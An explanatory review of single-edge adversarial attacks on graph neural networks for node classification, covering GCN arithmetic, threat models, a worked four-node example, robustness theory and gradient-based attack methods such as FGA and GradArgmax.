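# Single-Edge Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks

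## Node classification on graphs and what a single-edge attack is

A single-edge attack changes one connection in a graph so that a graph neural network (GNN) gives a chosen node the wrong label. A GNN computes an output for each node from that node's own data and the data of nodes near it. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a doctoral thesis, lists product recommendation, content filtering on social media and predicting drug interactions among the uses of GNNs. Because a GNN uses data from neighbouring nodes, an attacker who cannot alter the GNN or the chosen node's data may still change that node's label by adding or deleting a connection.

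### Graphs, matrices and labels

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Much of the research on attacks uses a small graph called Cora, in which each node is a scientific paper and an edge joins two papers if either cites the other. Studies that report results on "Cora" do not always use the same graph. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, give its size as 2,708 papers and 5,429 links. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, count 5,278 links, and Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, count 5,069, probably because each group cleaned the data differently. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, use another extract, Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links,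 but label their results "Cora".

An adjacency matrix, A, stores the links. For Cora it has 2,708 rows and 2,708 columns, and the entry Aᵤᵥ is 1 if papers u and v are linked and 0 if not. Links have no direction here, so Aᵤᵥ and Aᵥᵤ are always equal. The sum of a row is the paper's degree, the number of neighbours it has, which averages about four. Almost all the entries are 0, because only about one in 700 of the 3,665,278 possible pairs of papers is linked. An edge flip adds a link by changing a 0 to a 1, or deletes one by changing a 1 to a 0.

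A second matrix, X, holds the features, which are data about each individual node. In Cora, each paper has a row of 1,433 entries, one for every word in a fixed vocabulary, and each entry records whether the paper contains that word. Each paper also has a label, one of seven subjects such as neural networks or theory.

Node classification is the task of predicting labels for all the nodes in a graph when only some are known. Kipf and Welling train on 20 labelled papers per subject, or 140 in all, but their network processes the words and links of every paper during training, including those whose labels it must later predict. Researchers call this setup transductive, so the nodes an attacker targets are already part of the training data.

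### The two-layer graph convolutional network

The GNN that researchers attack most often is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. With two layers, the usual number, it computes

Z = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â · X · W₁) · W₂)

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices that the network learns in training. Z has one row per paper and one column per subject, and each row holds the probabilities that the network assigns to the seven subjects.

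The matrix Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. The first adds a link from every node to itself, so that a paper's own words count along with its neighbours'. The second scales each entry by the degrees of the two nodes it connects. If dᵤ and dᵥ are the degrees of u and v, then for every linked pair, and for every node paired with itself,

Âᵤᵥ = 1 / √((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1))

and all other entries are zero. Take a paper with three links. Its own row gets the weight 1/4. A neighbour with eight links gets 1/√(4 × 9), or 1/6, while a neighbour whose only link is this one gets 1/√(4 × 2), about 0.35. Neighbours with many links of their own thus count for less. People often describe the operation as averaging over a node and its neighbours, which is close enough, although the weights need not add up to 1.

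The first layer multiplies X by W₁, which reduces each paper's 1,433 word entries to a much shorter list of numbers. Multiplying by Â then replaces each paper's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists, and ReLU sets any negative number to zero. The second layer mixes the resulting lists in the same way, and W₂ converts them into seven scores per paper. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a paper's correct subject, summed over the 140 labelled papers.

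Because the network mixes word lists twice, a paper can receive words from papers up to two links away. Suppose paper P is linked to Q, and Q to R, but P and R are not linked. After the first layer, Q's list contains a share of R's words. After the second, P's list contains a share of Q's, including some of R's words. Words from papers three links away would need a third layer. Links slightly further out still have a small influence, because a link between R and a more distant paper raises R's degree and so lowers the weight of R's words at Q.

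This mixing is the reason to use the network. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.56 for a two-layer network that ignored the links and 0.80 for a two-layer GCN. The gain depends on neighbours being alike. Zhu and colleagues measure this with the edge homophily ratio, the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label. A graph with a ratio near 1 is homophilous, and one with a ratio near 0 is heterophilous. Cora is strongly homophilous, with a ratio of 0.81, because its papers mostly cite others on their own subject. Zhu and colleagues found an accuracy of 87% on it for the GCN and 75% for a network that used only the papers' words. On Texas, a graph of 183 nodes with a ratio of 0.11, the GCN did worse, with 59% against 82% for the network that ignored the links. Squirrel and Chameleon, two graphs of linked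 Wikipedia pages that attack researchers often use as heterophilous test cases, have ratios of 0.22 and 0.23.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

How easily a node can be pushed into another class depends partly on how firmly the network already classifies it. The usual measure is the margin, which Ngo and colleagues define as the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Suppose the GCN gives a theory paper a probability of 0.55 for theory, 0.30 for neural networks and small amounts for the remaining subjects, so that the margin is 0.25. If a change to the graph moved 0.13 from theory to neural networks, the probabilities would be 0.42 and 0.43, the margin would be −0.01, and the network would misclassify the paper. Some authors calculate the margin from logarithms of the probabilities or from the scores before softmax, which changes its size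 but not its sign.

An attacker picks a target node t and looks for an altered adjacency matrix, A′, that makes the margin M of t as low as possible:

minimise M(t; A′, W₁, W₂) over A′, subject to Σ |A′ᵤᵥ − Aᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ

The sum runs once over every pair of nodes, so it counts the edge flips, and the budget Δ is the largest number of flips allowed. The attack succeeds if the margin falls below zero. An attack with Δ = 1 is a single-edge attack. Zügner and colleagues use the same formulation apart from a few details. They maximise the gap in log-probability between the best wrong class and the original one, which is the margin with its sign reversed, and they let the attacker use the budget on features as well as edges. They also add conditions meant to keep the altered graph from looking suspicious.

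With a budget of one flip, brute force can solve the problem, at least on Cora with the network's weights fixed. There are 3,665,278 possible flips, and only 2,707 of them touch any given target node. A budget of two allows about 6.7 trillion combinations. Attack methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying every combination.

### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) motivates the problem with credit scoring. A model that uses relationships between users may learn that a person connected to many people with good credit probably has good credit too, and a criminal could exploit this by making connections on a social network. Suppose a lender has trained a GCN on a graph of its customers, and the model correctly labels a fraudster as a bad risk. The fraudster wants to pass the credit check by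 adding one connection. The difficulty depends on when the connection is added, where in the graph it lies, and how much the fraudster knows.

In an evasion attack, the graph changes after training. The lender trains its model in January, the fraudster links to a reliable customer in March, and the lender applies the January model to the March graph, with W₁ and W₂ unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the false connection is already in the data when the lender trains, so it changes the weights too. Poisoning is a harder problem for the attacker, who has to work out what the lender's training would produce from each altered graph. Zügner and colleagues argue that it is still the realistic case for node classification, because in the transductive setting the target is part of the graph on which the model trains. Their argument is strongest for a lender that retrains every time the graph changes,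 whereas one that retrains twice a year is open to evasion in the months between.

A direct attack changes the target's own edges, as when the fraudster links their own account to the reliable customer. An indirect attack changes only other edges. For example, the fraudster might take over a friend's account and link that to the reliable customer. Because the GCN uses information from nodes up to two steps away, this link can still affect how it classifies the fraudster. Zügner and colleagues introduced the distinction and call the indirect kind an influencer attack. They define a set of attacker nodes and require every changed edge to touch at least one of them. The attack is direct if the target is the only attacker node, and an influencer attack if the target is not in the set.

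Most authors sort attackers into three levels by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, like an employee of the lender who has copied the model file. A grey-box attacker, such as an outsider who has bought a leaked copy of the customer database, lacks the weights but has the training data and labels, and can use them to train a surrogate model on which to plan the attack. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor labels and has to learn from the outside, for instance by submitting applications and noting which ones the lender accepts.

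Definitions of a black-box attack vary. In the survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a black-box attacker has the full adjacency matrix and all the features, which is much more than most credit applicants would have. Dai and colleagues divide black-box attacks further by whether the attacker sees the model's confidence or only its decision, and by whether the attacker can query the model about the target or only about other cases. It therefore helps to check which definition a "black-box" result uses.

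In this literature, a "targeted" attack is usually one aimed at particular nodes, and an "untargeted" attack aims to lower the model's accuracy across the whole graph. Some papers instead use "targeted" for an attack that must produce a particular wrong label. In the fraudster's case there are only two labels, so producing any wrong label is the same as producing a particular one.

### Where the subject came from

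Researchers had known for some years that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Zügner and colleagues presented their work as the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. They pointed to three differences between graphs and images. First, an edge is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot adjust it gradually like a pixel's brightness. Second, nodes depend on one another, so an attacker can target one node by altering others. Third, a person can look at an altered image and judge whether anything seems wrong, but cannot do so with a graph of several thousand nodes.

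Dai and colleagues worked on the problem at the same time with different methods, including one that trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the classifier makes a mistake. In their main experiments on node classification, the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target and do nothing else, which they described as "the minimum modification one can do to the graph". *Graphfool* (2021) uses the name "single-edge attack" for an experiment that limited several attack methods to changing one edge each. The rationale was that attacks are easier to conceal when they change fewer edges.

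The obvious precedent is the one-pixel attack, in which Su and colleagues changed a single pixel to make a network misclassify an image. Dai and colleagues cite it among related work but do not compare it to deleting one edge. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) traces research on graph attacks with extremely small budgets back to the one-pixel attack. The parallel is loose because the one-pixel attacker chooses both a pixel and its colour, whereas the single-edge attacker chooses only which edge to change. Changing a pixel also affects only one image, but all the nodes share one graph, so a link that the fraudster adds for their own benefit may change how the lender classifies other customers nearby.

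## Why one edge can change a node's predicted label

An edge flip leaves the nodes' features alone. It changes Â, the matrix of weights with which a GCN mixes those features, and the effect is easiest to calculate in a network without the ReLU step. Zügner and colleagues used such a network as the surrogate model for Nettack, the attack they introduced. Without ReLU, the two layers collapse into

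Z = softmax(Â² · X · W)

where W is the product of W₁ and W₂. Each row of XW holds the class scores that a node would get from its own features alone. In an evasion attack neither X nor W changes, so an edge flip acts only through Â².

With two classes, let s be the vector whose entry for each node is the score for the target's correct class minus the score for the other class, computed from that node's own features. The target's entry in Â²s is its margin before softmax, and the network labels the target correctly if this margin is positive.

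### A four-node example

The target, t, has features that favour neither class, so its own score is 0. Its only neighbour, a, has a score of +1. Two other nodes, u and w, link only to each other, and each has a score of −1. Every node has one neighbour, so every non-zero weight in Â is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5. Node a's features can reach t by crossing the link in the first layer and staying in place in the second, or the reverse. Each route has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, so a's total weight on t is 0.5. The target therefore scores 0.5, and the network labels it correctly.

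Now the attacker links t to u. Both nodes go from one neighbour to two, and the weights on t change as follows.

| Node | Own score | Weight on t before | Weight on t after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0 |
| a | +1 | 0.500 | 0.340 | +0.340 |
| u | −1 | 0 | 0.222 | −0.222 |
| w | −1 | 0 | 0.136 | −0.136 |
| Total | | | | −0.018 |

The score has fallen below zero, so one edge has changed the label.

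A formula from Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, gives every weight in the table. Write d̃ for a node's degree plus one, to count the link from the node to itself. The weight of node j on t is

(Â²)ₜⱼ = 1/√(d̃ₜ d̃ⱼ) × Σₖ 1/d̃ₖ

where the sum runs over every node k that can serve as a stepping stone between j and t, including j and t themselves if they are neighbours. For u, the stepping stones are t and u, so the weight is 1/√(3 × 3) × (1/3 + 1/3), or 0.222. For w, the only stepping stone is u, and the weight is 1/√(3 × 2) × 1/3, or 0.136.

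The edge lowered t's score by 0.518. Of this drop, 0.222 came from u's features and 0.136 from w's. The features of w reached t in the second layer, even though the attacker did not change w. The remaining 0.160 came from degree renormalisation. Because t had one more neighbour, a's weight fell from 0.500 to 0.340. The attack needed all three effects, since t would have scored 0.204 without u's features, 0.118 without w's, and 0.142 without the renormalisation.

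The same edge lowers node a's score from 0.5 to 0.281, because u is now two steps away from it.

The same mechanism works in a network with ReLU, but the linear calculation is no longer exact. If u's features push an entry in t's intermediate list below zero, ReLU sets it to zero, and pushing it further down has no effect. Some of the damage in the linear calculation may therefore not occur. The network with ReLU may also magnify some differences that a linear one would average away.

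### Degree and starting margin

Suppose t has four neighbours like a instead of one. Its score before the attack is then 0.885, and the same edge to u lowers it only to 0.556. The extra neighbours raise the starting score and also reduce the drop caused by the edge, from 0.518 to 0.330, because each neighbour of a well-connected node has a smaller weight. If the attacker keeps linking t to further pairs like u and w, the score falls to 0.301, then 0.094, then −0.080, so changing the label takes four edges instead of one.

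The starting margin also matters when the degree stays the same. An edge that changes the label of a node near the boundary between two classes may not change the label of a node with slightly clearer features. If t's own features gave it a score of +0.2 in the original graph, its clean score would rise to 0.6 and the edge to u would lower it to about 0.060, so the attack would fail. Any score above about 0.047 from its own features would prevent the label change.

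*The Confidence Trap* (2026) puts the comparison between margin and damage into a formula, which its attack uses to avoid edges that would change the label. Let m be the predicted class and n the runner-up, with probabilities pₘ and pₙ. For a flip of the pair (i, j), the label should stay the same as long as

(pₘ − pₙ) + ∂(pₘ − pₙ)/∂Aᵢⱼ × ΔAᵢⱼ > 0

where ΔAᵢⱼ is +1 for an added edge and −1 for a deleted one. The first term is the starting margin, and the second estimates how much the flip changes it. The estimate can be poor, because it extends to a whole edge a rate of change that holds only for a tiny one. In the four-node graph, the derivative of t's raw score for the pair t–u is −1, which puts the score after the attack at −0.5 when the true value is −0.018. As the new link strengthens, it raises the degrees of t and u, so each further increment counts for less.

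Other researchers have derived limits on how far edge changes can disturb the network as a whole. *ASEHybrid* (2026) proves that K edge changes alter Â by at most a constant times K/d̃ₘᵢₙ, where d̃ₘᵢₙ is the smallest degree in the graph plus one. The alteration is measured by the operator norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any vector of length one. Because the constant depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest degrees, the limit is tight when all nodes have many neighbours but of little use for a citation graph, where some papers have one link and others have dozens. In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020) derived an upper bound from which they conclude that these networks are stable when the rewired edges join high-degree nodes. That agrees with the example, but an upper bound cannot show that an edge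 between low-degree nodes will do harm.

Bounds of this kind also don't account for node features. If u and w had scores of +1, the edge t–u would change Â in the same way, but t's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.699. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) accounts for node features by calculating the expected change over a distribution of them, whereas earlier work mostly calculated the worst case. The expected change depends jointly on which edges change and how the features of different nodes correlate.

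### Adding an edge against deleting one

Deleting t–a from the original four-node graph leaves t with no neighbours, so its score is that of its own features, 0, which is on the decision boundary. The deletion therefore removes all the evidence for the right class without pushing t into the wrong one. Adding an edge can do more because it brings in evidence for the wrong class and dilutes the evidence for the right one.

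Deletion can succeed when the target already has a neighbour from the other class. Suppose that t starts with two neighbours like a, and u as a third, and scores 0.244. Deleting the link to one of the neighbours like a raises u's weight and produces exactly the graph that the attacker built earlier, which scores −0.018.

The attacker also has far more edges to add than to delete, about 2,700 compared with four for an average Cora paper, and so can choose the most damaging addition from a much longer list. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) tried adding or deleting each possible edge at each target node, one at a time. Additions could change the predicted label of more than five times as many Cora nodes as deletions could.

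### The breakdown point

Chen and colleagues trace the weakness to the weighted mean that a GCN uses to combine neighbours. They use the breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics, which studies how estimates behave when some of the data are wrong. For a function f applied to a set N of clean inputs and m extra inputs of any value, the breakdown point is the smallest share of extra inputs, m/(|N| + m), that can move the result arbitrarily far from its clean value.

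For a mean, m = 1 is enough. If n numbers have a mean of μ and someone adds a number x, the new mean is

μ + (x − μ)/(n + 1)

which grows without limit as x does. The weights in a GCN are always positive, so the same holds for its weighted mean, and its breakdown point is 1/(|N| + 1), the lowest value possible. Here N includes the node itself, so a paper with four links has a breakdown point of 1/6. A median has a breakdown point of 1/2, which is why Chen and colleagues propose it as a defence.

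This is also a reason for an attacker to add edges rather than delete them. Deleting some of the inputs to a mean leaves only ordinary values, so the mean cannot become infinite.

The main weakness of the breakdown-point argument is that no real node has an infinite value. Chen and colleagues concede this but reply that "a node with a rather different value is enough". Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, make a similar concession but defend the breakdown point as a worst-case measure, arguing that a determined attacker will pick nodes with very different features anyway.

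But when an attacker can change only one edge, the difference between an infinite shift in the mean and a finite one matters. The breakdown point of a mean falls as the number of neighbours rises, so by this measure well-connected nodes are more fragile. The example with four neighbours suggests the opposite, because t kept its label there even though its breakdown point was 1/6, while the same edge changed the label of the one-neighbour version, whose breakdown point was 1/3. To change the label of t with four neighbours, u and w would have needed scores of about −3.6 instead of −1. One edge is enough if the graph contains nodes that extreme. Otherwise, the breakdown point does not help predict the outcome.

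Degree matters again if x, in the formula for the mean, can lie at most a distance R from μ. One added input then shifts the mean by at most R/(n + 1), which shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), which studies attackers who add new nodes to a graph, derives a bound that depends on the same two quantities, the difference between the new node's features and the average of the existing neighbours, and the relative change in degree.

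Geisler and colleagues also use the maxbias curve, which gives the largest deviation that a given share of bad inputs can cause, instead of the share at which the deviation becomes unlimited. In an example with real attack edges, about 25% of outliers moved the output beyond the region that the clean inputs span. One added edge makes up at least a quarter of a node's inputs only if the node had two neighbours or fewer. The 25% figure comes from one node in one graph, and an output can cross the boundary between two classes without leaving that region.

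### Low-degree targets and low-degree attacking nodes

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, prove that targets with fewer neighbours are easier to attack. They also prove that the attacking node, the one at the other end of the added edge, changes the target more when it has fewer neighbours.

The proof uses a single-layer GCN. Each node's features are a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of its class, the target's neighbours all belong to its own class, and the attacker can only add edges. Every possible edge is assumed to carry the same amount of "noise", meaning the harmful information that a new neighbour brings. Let n be the target's degree plus one, e the attacking node's degree plus one, and D the graph's average degree plus one. After the attack, the target's features contain its own class with a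 weight of n/√((n + 1)D) and the attacking node's class with a weight of 1/√((n + 1)(e + 1)). As n rises, the weight on the correct class grows and the weight on the wrong class shrinks. As e rises, the weight on the wrong class shrinks and the weight on the correct class doesn't change. An added edge therefore does more harm when the target or the attacking node has a lower degree.

The formulas rank targets correctly but do not explain why one edge is so often enough. Dividing the weight on the correct class by the weight on the wrong one gives

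n × √((e + 1)/D)

and the label changes only if this falls below 1, assuming that the trained weights favour no class. In Cora, D is about 5. For a target with one neighbour and an attacking node with one neighbour, the ratio is 1.55, and for a target with nine neighbours it is 7.75. Even an attacking node with no links at all leaves the ratio at 1.26 for a target with one neighbour. In this model, then, no single edge could change the label of any Cora paper that has a link, whereas Chen and colleagues found that one edge could do so for most of them. Real papers are harder to classify than the model assumes. Their words fit several subjects at once, some of their neighbours belong to other classes, and some potential attacking nodes carry much stronger evidence for their class than the target's neighbours carry for theirs.

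The proof's single-layer assumption also seriously limits its claim about attacking nodes. If u in the four-node graph had eight neighbours like w instead of one, its weight on t after the attack would drop from 0.333 to 0.183 with one layer, as the proof predicts. With two layers, u's own weight would drop from 0.222 to 0.079, but the combined weight of these neighbours would rise from 0.136 to 0.327. The target would end up at −0.066, slightly worse than before. A well-connected attacking node can thus be as harmful as an isolated one if its neighbours all support the wrong class and have few other links. Few well-connected nodes in a real graph would meet both conditions, and the attacking nodes that Fang and colleagues selected in Cora averaged fewer than two neighbours.

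Fang and colleagues then drop the assumption of equal noise and argue that, between two attacking nodes of the same degree, the one less similar to the target does more damage. This is plausible, but the proof fits awkwardly with its setup, in which a node's features encode only its class. Any two nodes of different classes are then equally dissimilar, so there are no degrees of similarity to compare. Their edge score still holds. It multiplies the weight the new neighbour will receive by its dissimilarity to the target, because neither factor alone identifies the worst edge.

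### Why attacks join unlike nodes

In the four-node graph, the harmful edge joined t to a node from the other class. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove that under certain conditions a harmful added edge in a homophilous graph must do the same. They consider a two-layer network without ReLU that averages equally over each node and its neighbours. Every node has the same share h of neighbours in its own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. If h is at least 1 divided by the number of classes, the target's loss rises only when the attacker adds an edge to a node of another class or deletes an edge to a node of the same class. They also show that changing one of the target's own edges does more damage than changing an edge one step further away.

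In the clean training graph, the average over a theory paper and its neighbours consists mostly of theory words, so the network learns to give a high theory score when the share of theory words is high. Adding an edge to a paper from another subject lowers that share and can change the predicted label, while an edge to another theory paper raises it and so cannot hurt the prediction.

In a strongly heterophilous graph, this logic can reverse. If members of a class seldom link to one another, a typical member's average contains few features of its own class, so another neighbour from that class makes a node's average less typical. Zhu, Jin and colleagues find that adding an edge between two nodes of the same class is then the harmful change, but only if both nodes have many neighbours. If the target has few neighbours, its own features make up so much of the average that another neighbour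 of the same class still helps.

The reversal happens only under strict conditions. With five classes and a target with ten neighbours, the attacking node needs at least seven neighbours. Even if it has unlimited neighbours, the reversal requires that fewer than about 13% of each node's neighbours belong to its own class. Most attacking nodes in practice have few neighbours, so attackers usually join unlike nodes in heterophilous graphs too.

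The theorem's proof makes two simplifications. It keeps the averaging weights fixed when the attacker adds an edge, which leaves out renormalisation, the source of 0.160 of the 0.518 lost in the four-node example. It also bases the new neighbour's weight on that neighbour's degree, whereas in a plain average over the target's neighbours the weight depends on the target's degree. The direction of the result for homophilous graphs does not depend on this, but the exact thresholds for heterophilous graphs do, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

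To test the conclusion outside the idealised setting, Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran Nettack with a budget of one edge against ordinary GCNs. On all three citation graphs, every successful attack reduced homophily. On FB100, a graph of Facebook friendships with two classes, half of the successful edges joined nodes with the same true label, but every successful edge joined nodes that the GCN had labelled differently before the attack. The GCN had already misclassified some of the attacking nodes. This fits the arithmetic, because a score in s depends on what the network infers from a node's features, whether or not that inference is correct.

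### Sums, maxima and attention

GNNs other than the GCN combine neighbours differently, which changes what a single edge can do. If a node has four neighbours whose values for some entry are all 1, their mean is 1, their sum is 4 and their maximum is 1. Adding a neighbour with a value of −1 lowers the mean to 0.6 and the sum to 3 but leaves the maximum at 1.

With sum aggregation, adding an edge doesn't rescale the existing neighbours' contributions, and the new neighbour contributes in full however many others there are. A high degree therefore protects a node only by giving the new neighbour a larger total to overcome. Geisler and colleagues point out that a single outlier can distort a sum by any amount.

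When the network takes the maximum of the neighbours' values, an added neighbour can raise an entry but not lower it. In the example, a value of −10 would have no effect, while +10 would replace the result. This limit gives little protection, because an intermediate list has many entries, some of which count against the correct class, and the attacker can look for a node with a high value in one of those. Deleting an edge lowers the maximum only if the deleted neighbour alone held the highest value.

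*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) gives formulas for these limits when some of a node's edges are uncertain. For a maximum, the upper limit is the highest value among all certain and uncertain neighbours, and the lower limit is the highest value among the certain ones, if there are any. For a mean, the upper limit is the peak of the running average as the uncertain neighbours are added one by one, from highest value to lowest.

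In theory, attention looks like the most promising option. A graph attention network (GAT) calculates a separate weight for each neighbour from the features of the two nodes, and the weights add up to 1. In the four-node graph with one layer, t's score after the attack would be a's weight minus u's weight. A GAT that gave u a lower weight than a would still label t correctly, and equal weights would leave t exactly on the boundary.

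In practice, the attention weights are often close to equal. *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) reports that a GAT trained on Cora or on Citeseer, another citation graph, tends to spread its attention uniformly, even over large neighbourhoods. Its aggregation then behaves much like a mean.

Experiments disagree about whether GATs resist attack better than GCNs. Fang and colleagues found that Nettack, with as many added edges as the target had neighbours, succeeded against 90% of targets in Cora for a GCN and 74% for a GAT. With a budget of the same size, Zhu, Jin and colleagues measured an accuracy on attacked Cora nodes of 18% for the GCN and 14% for the GAT. Fang and colleagues left the trained network unchanged, while Zhu, Jin and colleagues retrained it on the altered graph, which may have taught the GAT to attend to the false edges. Neither group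 used a version of Nettack designed for attention, so the GAT may have done better in Fang and colleagues' experiment partly because the attack was built for a different network.

### Changing features instead of edges

An attacker who alters features faces a different calculation, because Â stays the same. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, solve it exactly for a GCN without ReLU. If the attacker changes the feature matrix by ΔX, the output of an L-layer network changes by Âᴸ · ΔX · W. They look for the ΔX that makes this change as large as possible, measured by its operator norm, when the sum of the squared feature changes may not exceed a budget γ. The solution is

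ΔX = √γ · v · w₁ᵀ

Here w₁ is a single direction in feature space that depends only on the trained weights, and every node moves in that direction. The vector v gives the distance each node moves. It depends only on the graph, and each node's entry is proportional to √d̃, so a paper with 35 links moves three times as far as a paper with three.

Mafi and colleagues' feature attack favours high-degree nodes, while the most harmful single edges lead to low-degree nodes, because the two attacks have different goals. The feature attack maximises the disturbance to the whole graph. A well-connected node passes less of its features along each link, by a factor of 1/√d̃, but it has about d̃ links, so its total influence grows with √d̃. The single-edge attack targets one node, t, and gains nothing from influence on the rest of the graph. If the feature attack aimed to move t alone, the same mathematics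 would divide the budget in proportion to each node's weight on t. In a one-layer network, that would put the largest changes on t's low-degree neighbours.

Their result also relies on approximations. They remove ReLU, and for graphs like Cora, where a word is either present or absent, they let features change by fractions and then round the answer to whole words. More importantly for the comparison, changing a feature adds to the target's input without reducing any neighbour's weight, while adding an edge brings in a new neighbour's features and also shrinks the weight of every existing neighbour.

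## Choosing the edge from the gradient for each pair of nodes

Gradient methods estimate the effect of every possible edge flip from a single calculation. This is much faster but less accurate than running the network once for each flip, which would find the most damaging edge.

### How a yes-or-no edge gets a gradient

Training a neural network uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. This takes about as long as running the network a few times. A GCN's loss also depends on the adjacency matrix A, so an attacker can hold the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of A.

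A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but an entry of A can only be 0 or 1. Attackers can ignore this restriction while they differentiate because the GCN formula is also defined for fractional entries. An entry of 0.3 is a link at three-tenths of full strength. It adds 0.3 to the degree of each node it joins and, before the scaling by degree, passes on three-tenths as much of each node's features.

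For a target node t, let Lₜ be the loss on t alone. The pairwise gradient, or link gradient, of nodes i and j is

gᵢⱼ = ∂Lₜ/∂Aᵢⱼ

The gradient gᵢⱼ exists for absent links too, because an absent link has a strength of 0. If the gradient is positive for an absent link, the loss would start to rise as the link's strength increased from 0, so adding the link looks harmful. If it is negative for an existing link, the loss would start to rise as the link weakened, so deleting the link looks harmful. The estimated change in the loss from a flip is gᵢⱼ for an addition and −gᵢⱼ for a deletion.

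Dai and colleagues compute the same quantity with a method that works for any GNN that combines messages from neighbours. They multiply the message between each pair of nodes by a coefficient, which is 1 if the nodes are linked and 0 if they are not. This does not change the network's output, but the loss now has a derivative with respect to each coefficient.

Most software saves memory by storing only the edges that exist in a graph. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* that backpropagation then yields gradients only for those edges, so the attack can delete edges but not add them. To add edges, an attacker must also store zeros for at least the unconnected pairs under consideration.

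### The Fast Gradient Attack

*Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced FGA, a simple attack based on the pairwise gradient. The motivation was privacy as well as security, since a person might want to rewire a few links to stop an algorithm from identifying them.

1. Train a two-layer GCN on the original graph.
2. Compute gᵢⱼ for every pair of nodes, present or absent.
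3. Replace gᵢⱼ and gⱼᵢ with their average, and set the gradient of each node with itself to zero.
4. Discard every pair whose gradient corresponds to an impossible change, which means a positive gradient for a link that already exists or a negative one for a link that does not.
5. Flip the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient.
6. Recompute the gradients on the altered graph and repeat until the budget runs out.

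Step 3 is necessary because backpropagation treats Aᵢⱼ and Aⱼᵢ as separate numbers, while an undirected link changes both. The two gradients can be very different. In the four-node graph, the gradient for the entry in row t and column u contains the whole effect of linking t to u, and the gradient for the entry in row u and column t is zero. The first entry controls what t receives from u, and the second controls what u receives from t. Because t does not yet receive anything from u, changing what u receives cannot affect t.

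Step 4 matters because the pair with the largest gradient in magnitude may be unusable. If a node not linked to t has features that strongly support t's correct class, linking the two would lower the loss, so the pair's gradient is negative and may be large in magnitude. A negative gradient corresponds to deleting a link, but this pair has none, so FGA moves on to the next pair.

FGA has direct, indirect and unlimited versions, and the unlimited version considers every pair of nodes. In a single-edge attack, the loop runs once, so the recomputation in step 6 never happens.

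The gradient is computed with the model's weights fixed, but Chen, Wu and colleagues tested FGA as a poisoning attack, in which the model is retrained on the altered graph. They also tested the altered graphs on five other graph-learning methods, none of which had supplied the gradients. Direct FGA needed about half as many flips as Nettack to change a GCN's predicted label for a Cora node. It also ran faster, which they attribute to Nettack selecting candidate links by degree distribution at every step.

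### GradArgmax

Dai and colleagues published a similar attack, GradArgmax, in the same year. It also adds a link where the gradient is positive and deletes one where it is negative, choosing the pairs with the largest absolute gradients. (Zhu, Shan and colleagues print this rule in *DeepInsight* with the signs reversed, which would lower the loss.) When only one edge can be changed, GradArgmax and FGA choose the same flip if they use the same network and consider the same pairs. When more edges can be changed, their choices can differ because FGA recomputes its gradients after each flip, while GradArgmax, according to Li and colleagues, computes them only once.

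The attacks differ more importantly in which pairs they consider. Dai and colleagues limit the attacker to a few changes among nodes within a set number of steps of each other. They reason that a friendship between two people with no friends in common would look suspicious on a social network. The rule makes attacks harder to notice, but it excludes many of the most damaging edges. In a homophilous citation graph, the most harmful neighbour to add is a paper on an unrelated subject, which usually lies several steps from the target. In the four-node graph, the target's side contains only t and a, so the rule would forbid the edge to u that changes t's label.

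GradArgmax also scales badly. It needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, so the computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. Cora's matrix has about 7.3 million entries. Pubmed is a citation graph with about seven times as many papers, and its matrix has 53 times as many entries. The largest graph that Dai and colleagues attacked contains 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards from one day of online trading, and its full matrix would have 5.7 trillion entries.

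These problems had little effect in the main node-classification experiments, where the attacker could only delete one edge near the target. On all four graphs, GradArgmax lowered the classifier's accuracy to within about one percentage point of the lowest that exhaustive search could achieve. With few candidates to compare, even a rough ranking will often put the best edge first.

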